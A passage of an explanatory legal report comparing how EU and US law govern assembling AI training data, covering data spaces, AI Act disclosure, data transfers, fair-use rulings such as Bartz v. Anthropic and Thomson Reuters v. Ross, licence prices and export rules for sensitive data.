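Common European data spaces are arrangements for sharing data within a field such as farming, energy or transport. The health data space has the most detailed law. From March 2029, the lab that wanted ten million discharge summaries could apply to a national health data body for a permit, and training algorithms is an accepted purpose. Patients can opt out. The lab would have to work in a secure environment and could take out only anonymous results, so it would need to show that its trained model had not memorised any patient's data. This is closer to China's preferred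 approach, in which customers can use data but not see it, than to an open download.

No frontier developer appears to have named a European data space or a registered intermediary as a source of training data. As in China, the known purchases were direct deals.

### What a lab must disclose, and to whom

Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. In the Commission's template for the summary, providers report the size of the data in broad ranges, the names of large public datasets, which crawlers they used and when, and whether they trained on users' data or on text generated by other models.

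For scraped text, the lab must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. A lab that crawled ten million domains would list a million, far more than Chinese labs tell the public. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, the lab only has to say that it has such agreements and what kinds of content they cover, which is why Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 reveals so little about its licensed datasets.

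Cornelißen reports that the Advocate General pointed to these summaries when he considered how authors could check that labs respect their opt-outs. A large newspaper can use them to check, but the owner of a small site outside the top 10% cannot. The summary may help rights holders start a lawsuit, and it does not protect the lab from one, because the Munich court held in the Suno case that complying with the AI Act is no defence to a copyright claim.

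The Commission's AI Office can learn a good deal more than the public:

| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The public | The published summary, including the largest scraped domains |
| The AI Office | On request, where the data came from, how the lab selected it, and the computing power and time used in training |
| Data protection regulators | During an investigation, the lab's records on personal data and its risk assessments |
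| Courts and claimants | Evidence that a judge orders the lab to produce |

The documentation in the second row includes the amount of computing used, which China's training data standard does not cover. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ for pre-training DeepSeek's larger V4 model is 3% below this threshold, so post-training could put the model over it. DeepSeek would then have to notify the Commission and assess dangers such as help with cyber attacks.

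Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to test models, require changes, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require the Office to check a corpus work by work for copyright. The Office also has no list of forbidden political opinions, so the answers to its requests should reveal much less about how a model handles politics than a Chinese filing does.

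### Taking data out of the EU

A European lab that rents servers abroad can send non-personal data there without permission, unless a specific law, contract or security rule forbids it. It can send personal data only by one of several legal routes. Transfers are free to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. For other countries, the lab usually signs standard contractual clauses with the recipient and checks whether local law would undermine them. As in China, letting someone abroad read data stored at home counts as a transfer.

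China has no EU adequacy decision, and transferring personal data there under contract is difficult. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that Chinese law protected that data adequately. A Chinese lab that wanted to train in China on its European users' chats would face the same problem.

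The Data Act also requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data they hold in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. If an American or Chinese agency demanded a lab's corpus from its cloud provider, and no international agreement covered the request, the provider could comply only if the foreign legal system met certain conditions, such as requiring orders to be specific, reasoned and open to court review. The rule does not stop the lab from sending the files abroad itself.

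The EU does not require an export licence based on what a general-purpose model was trained on, although ordinary controls on military and dual-use technology still apply. But the GDPR can apply to a model's weights. The Data Protection Board says a model is not anonymous if someone could extract personal data from it with means they are reasonably likely to use. A lab that cannot rule this out may have to treat sending its model abroad as a transfer of personal data.

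## Assembling the same training data in the United States, and the three regimes compared

The Munich judges who ruled against Suno applied American copyright law to its training and found no fair use. American judges have so far ruled more favorably for developers of general-purpose models, at least on the training itself. A lab in San Francisco also doesn't have to complete a filing before it launches a chatbot, but there is no national register where it can check who has rights in a dataset.

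### Contracts, secrets and one register

American law gives nobody property rights in facts. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that copyright protects originality, not the effort of collecting facts. A company that compiles records at great expense therefore has no equivalent of the European database right. It can keep the records secret and sell access by contract. *The Legal Construction of Data Property Rights* (Ji, 2026) calls this de facto ownership.

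An American lift company could sell its repair reports to a lab on whatever terms the two agreed, but the contract would bind only the lab. If the reports leaked, the company could sue anyone who used them with reason to know they were stolen, provided it had taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Once the reports were lawfully public, anyone could use the facts in them, though copyright might still protect the technicians' wording.

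The United States has one voluntary register that matters a great deal to labs, the Copyright Office's. Authors can generally claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, only if they registered the work before someone infringed it. These damages usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 for wilful infringement. Whether a claim is worth bringing can therefore depend on registration, whereas a Chinese data certificate only helps to prove a claim.

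Scraping public pages is fairly safe legally. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that such scraping probably does not violate the main anti-hacking statute. In 2024 a California judge ruled that Meta's terms of use did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. A lab takes more risk if it breaks technical protections or opens accounts, because opening an account means accepting the site's terms. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws such as California's largely exempt information that people have made public.

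### Three rulings on fair use

To decide whether copying is fair, American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. They have decided most AI cases on the first and last. A use is "transformative", and more likely to be fair, if it has a new purpose or character.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, and so was scanning the books Anthropic had bought. But, as Ohio State University Libraries explain, he refused to rule for Anthropic on the pirated copies it had collected in a central library. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users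 copies of their books, so he did not have to decide whether that would be infringement.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over its Llama models. He found the use highly transformative, so the authors "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor", market harm (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Meta Copyright AI Success in Recent Legal Battles*). They had too little evidence that Llama hurt their sales. But Chhabria thought other authors could often win by showing market dilution, meaning that a model floods the market with competing books. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering". Alsup had rejected much the same market dilution theory, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to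 write well.

Meta had also downloaded its books from shadow libraries, large collections of pirated works. The plaintiffs say the downloading also shared their books with other users. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* notes that neither side had asked for a ruling on that claim, so Meta could still lose over how it got the books.

The only appeal ruling so far went against the developer, Ross Intelligence, which built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), contractors wrote about 25,000 memos as training data, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson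 Reuters' research service. The passage labelled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a ruling that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. Ross never showed the headnotes to its users, but it had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The appeal did not cover damages. Ross shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

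The decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Ross trained on a competitor's work to replace that competitor, while Anthropic and Meta trained on novels and other books to build general assistants. A Chinese court applying the substitution test might well make the same distinction. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, but that lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases soon. That reasoning would clearly be a problem for a lab that trained a legal assistant on headnotes.

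Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A headnote has to restate a point of law accurately and briefly, so its writer has a limited choice of wording. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the trial judge had also counted Thomson Reuters' lost chance to license its data as market harm. If other courts follow him, every licence a lab signs could make unlicensed training look more harmful.

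### What Anthropic paid

Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated books for $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, puts this at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and lawyers' fees. By April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, from October 2025 to September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

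The seven million downloads led to payment for fewer than half a million works, partly because many were duplicates and partly because only books with a timely copyright registration qualified. The settlement covers past copying for training, but not what Claude writes or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the company did not buy a licence. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models.

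The price per work was not far from what a Chinese court might award. The award in the earlier Ultraman case was RMB 10,000, about half as much, which would still come to roughly $700 million for 482,460 works. The total costs differ so much because an American class action lets a few authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Chinese courts rarely combine copyright claims on anything like this scale.

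### The cases still open

The largest pending dispute combines lawsuits by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. He had not ruled by mid-November. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the US government filed a brief in favour of fair use.

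Publishers are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works. Damages would be $8.1 billion at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, and more than $32 billion at the rate Anthropic paid. The total could be far lower, because many articles may lack a timely registration and courts can count a whole collection as one work. Still, the risk of damages on this scale gives OpenAI a reason to sign licences, one that no Chinese developer has at home.

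Much depends on whether labs could realistically have paid for licences. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing at internet scale is impossible, and that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit do not prove a wider market exists. Creative Artists Agency, which represents performers and writers, argues that training licences are workable. Both may be right about different material, since a lab can negotiate with fifty publishers but could never find everyone who wrote a billion web pages.

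The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a middle position. Rijo reports that the foundation considers training likely to be fair use, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers. This view is close to the Advocate General's advice in the Like Company case. If American and European judges adopt it, labs will face more legal risk from their products' answers than from their training data.

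Music publishers' case against Anthropic in California shows how unsettled the law is. On 21 October the judge was open to the company's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called its arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

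### Licences and their prices

American labs buy data by private contract. They rarely announce the price, but reports by The Wall Street Journal, Reuters and the Authors Guild give the terms of a few deals:

| Buyer | Seller | Reported price | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | News articles |
| Google | Reddit | About $60 million a year | Users' posts |
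| Amazon | The New York Times | $20 million to $25 million a year | Articles, recipes and sports coverage |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins | $5,000 a book for three years, half of it for the author | Nonfiction books |

The first three deals are together worth at least $130 million a year, or nearly RMB 900 million. The Shanghai exchange reported RMB 1.1 billion of trade in 2023, much of it in products unsuitable for training language models. There is therefore better evidence of labs buying text in the United States, which has no state exchange, than in China. News Corp's credits resemble the data-for-services trades that Chinese officials began to encourage two years later.

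These prices cover more than training. OpenAI can show News Corp's articles in ChatGPT's answers, and Amazon can use the Times' work in its voice assistant. Some of the money probably also buys protection from lawsuits, which supports Sag's caution about treating licences as proof of a training market.

Licensed books are expensive. At about 100,000 tokens a book, HarperCollins' price works out to $50,000 per million tokens, whereas DeepSeek's larger model needed about 50 cents of computing to process the same number of tokens. Forum posts are cheaper, and Google would pay about $600 per million tokens if Reddit supplied 100 billion a year. No lab could afford to license a corpus of 30 trillion tokens at either price, so licences can only supplement the open web.

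Expert work attracts more money. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. That is more than seven times the combined annual value of the three news and forum deals.

### Federal data

Works that US government employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States, so a lab can copy reports, court opinions and weather records without permission. A 2019 law requires agencies to publish data in machine-readable form by default and to keep inventories of their data. Data.gov, the federal catalogue, listed 363,521 datasets in August 2026, according to staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

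Developers can have plenty of free text and still lack the examples they need for training. Ross had about ten million court opinions that anyone could use, but it still needed examples of which passages answered which questions, and it used Westlaw to get them with less work. Much federal data is also plentiful but was not prepared for training.

Newer programmes try to address this, mainly for science. The Commerce Department published guidelines in January 2025 on making its open data easier for generative AI to use. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is to use its supercomputers to train models on federal scientific datasets. The department has signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The mission could help models in fields such as fusion and materials, but no lab has shown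 that it improved a general-purpose model.

A lab that wanted ten million discharge summaries would do better to approach hospitals than the government. Federal health privacy rules let a hospital sell records without patients' consent once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier or an expert has certified that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The lab can then take a copy away, which Changzhi and the European health data space would not allow. MIMIC-IV, a free collection from a Boston hospital, has about 330,000 summaries, but users have to take a course, sign an agreement and use the data only for scientific research.

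### Disclosure in California

The main American duty to describe training data comes from a California law, AB 2013, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians and released since 2022. They have to post a summary of their datasets that covers:

- their sources or owners, and roughly how many data points they contain;
- whether they include copyrighted works or personal information;
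- whether the developer bought or licensed any of them;
- when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

The law requires only a high-level summary and, unlike the European template, no list of scraped domains. A developer can comply by saying it licensed some data, without naming a supplier or a price. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that even this limited disclosure would force it to reveal trade secrets.

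Federal law does not appear to impose a general duty to disclose training data. Federal officials can test models under voluntary agreements with some labs, and investigators can demand records with a warrant or subpoena, though the company can usually contest the demand in court. Opponents in a lawsuit may learn the most. In the New York case, the plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's training data under secure conditions, and the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The Supreme People's Court has now given Chinese rights holders a comparable way to get evidence, but they must first produce an output suspiciously similar to their work.

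### Sensitive data and China

Americans can send most data abroad freely. The main limit is a Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, that covers sensitive personal data going to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to companies and people tied to them. It applies above these amounts in any 12 months:

| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
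| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a device number and an email address | More than 100,000 people |

The rule bans selling or licensing such data to those countries. An American company may contract with suppliers and staff there if it meets federal security requirements. It may sell the data to buyers elsewhere if the contract forbids them to pass it on to a listed country.

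Suppose an American lab has the chat logs of two million users, and one in 50 has discussed an illness. The logs contain health data on 40,000 people, four times the threshold, so the lab could not license them to a developer in Beijing. It could hire a Chinese firm to label them, but only under the security requirements. Removing names would not help, because the rule, unlike Chinese export law, also covers anonymised data. The lab could send Common Crawl to Beijing, since the rule excludes information openly available to the public.

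The rule can also apply to a trained model. One of the Justice Department's examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the sensitive personal data it was trained on. If the developer knows or should know this, selling access to people in a listed country counts as selling the data. Chinese regulators have not said whether they would treat a model's weights the same way.

For other models, the United States nearly imposed limits similar to MOFCOM's. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in China's October draft. The rule would have exempted open weights and, unlike the Chinese draft, did not consider what data a model was trained on. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

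### The three regimes side by side

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for holding data | Holding, use and operation rights under state policy, with voluntary certificates | Database right for investors; access rights for users of connected products | Contract, trade secrets and copyright |
| Scraping | Unlawful if improper means harm a competitor and the market | Allowed within limits set by database and privacy law | Public pages mostly open; accounts and technical barriers add risk |
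| Copyright | No listed exception and no ruling on pre-training | Mining exception with opt-outs; courts divided on memorised works | Fair use, decided case by case |
| Market | State-backed exchanges, but mostly private deals | Private deals and neutral intermediaries | Private deals |
| Public supply | Authorised operators, often without a copy for the lab | Open data, with secure access to health records from 2029 | Federal works free of copyright; science programmes |
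| What the state sees | Filing before launch, with source records open to inspection | Public summary, with more for the AI Office on request | No general review; a state-level public summary |
| What may leave | Review of important and bulk personal data; draft licences for some models | Personal data only by approved legal routes | Nearly everything, except bulk sensitive data to six countries |

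Ji, who compares the same three systems, calls China's separation of rights the most ambitious attempt to reconcile privacy, security and the economic use of data. That is a fair description of the design. Ji's claim that European law largely fails to address the economic use of data is harder to accept, because the Data Act gives users a right to the data their machines produce, and two other laws set terms for intermediaries and hospital records. Europe, like China, has rules for a data market, but there is little sign that frontier labs use either market.

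Ji considers none of the three systems satisfactory and recommends combining Europe's exclusion of derived data from compulsory sharing with American contract techniques and China's registration, exchanges and accounting. American contracts have the best record of getting data to labs. The Chinese elements are less proven, and officials set back the accounting part two months after Ji's paper by halting new data-backed securities. The elements may also conflict, because a lab that pays for exclusive data gains little from a register in which several parties can hold the same rights.

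### Does America need a data strategy?

The Commission's staff want Congress to consider a national strategy that treats data as an economic asset. They point to China's advantage in industrial and robot data, and warn that Chinese rules for valuing and trading data could become international standards, which are hard to change later. The World Data Organization, which China launched in Beijing in early 2026, already has more than 200 members from 40 countries.

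Their own evidence weakens the case for copying China's market, since the exchanges have not drawn trade away from private deals. They count 478,205 open datasets from Chinese local and provincial governments, about a third more than data.gov lists. But this compares 257 local platforms with a single federal catalogue, and most of the Chinese data was incomplete in 2023.

They also ask whether American companies should record data as an asset, as Chinese ones may. This is the weakest proposal for AI, because a book value based on cost is a poor guide to whether data could improve a model. The proposal that federal agencies assess the value of their data within six months is more useful. Agencies already have to list their datasets, and if they also assessed how much each could improve a model, they would know which ones are worth cleaning and labelling. The case for public investment is strongest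 in robotics, where recordings are scarce everywhere.

### Different rules, similar labs

Labs in all three places start from Common Crawl, public code and text generated by other models. Some have also used the same pirated books. Anthropic and Meta took theirs from shadow libraries, and DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its DeepSeek-VL model lists about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, also a shadow library. This led to a severe penalty under American law in one case, but only years after the downloads.

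They also buy in similar ways, paying outside firms for expert work, and none is known to have bought a corpus through a state exchange or a registered intermediary. They do not name their suppliers unless the law requires it.

American and Chinese labs differ most clearly in what they pay authors and publishers. American labs have signed licences worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while Chinese labs' known purchases are mostly of expert work. Class actions and statutory damages explain this difference better than any policy on data markets. Statutory damages can also threaten foreign developers, as the pending California case against MiniMax shows.
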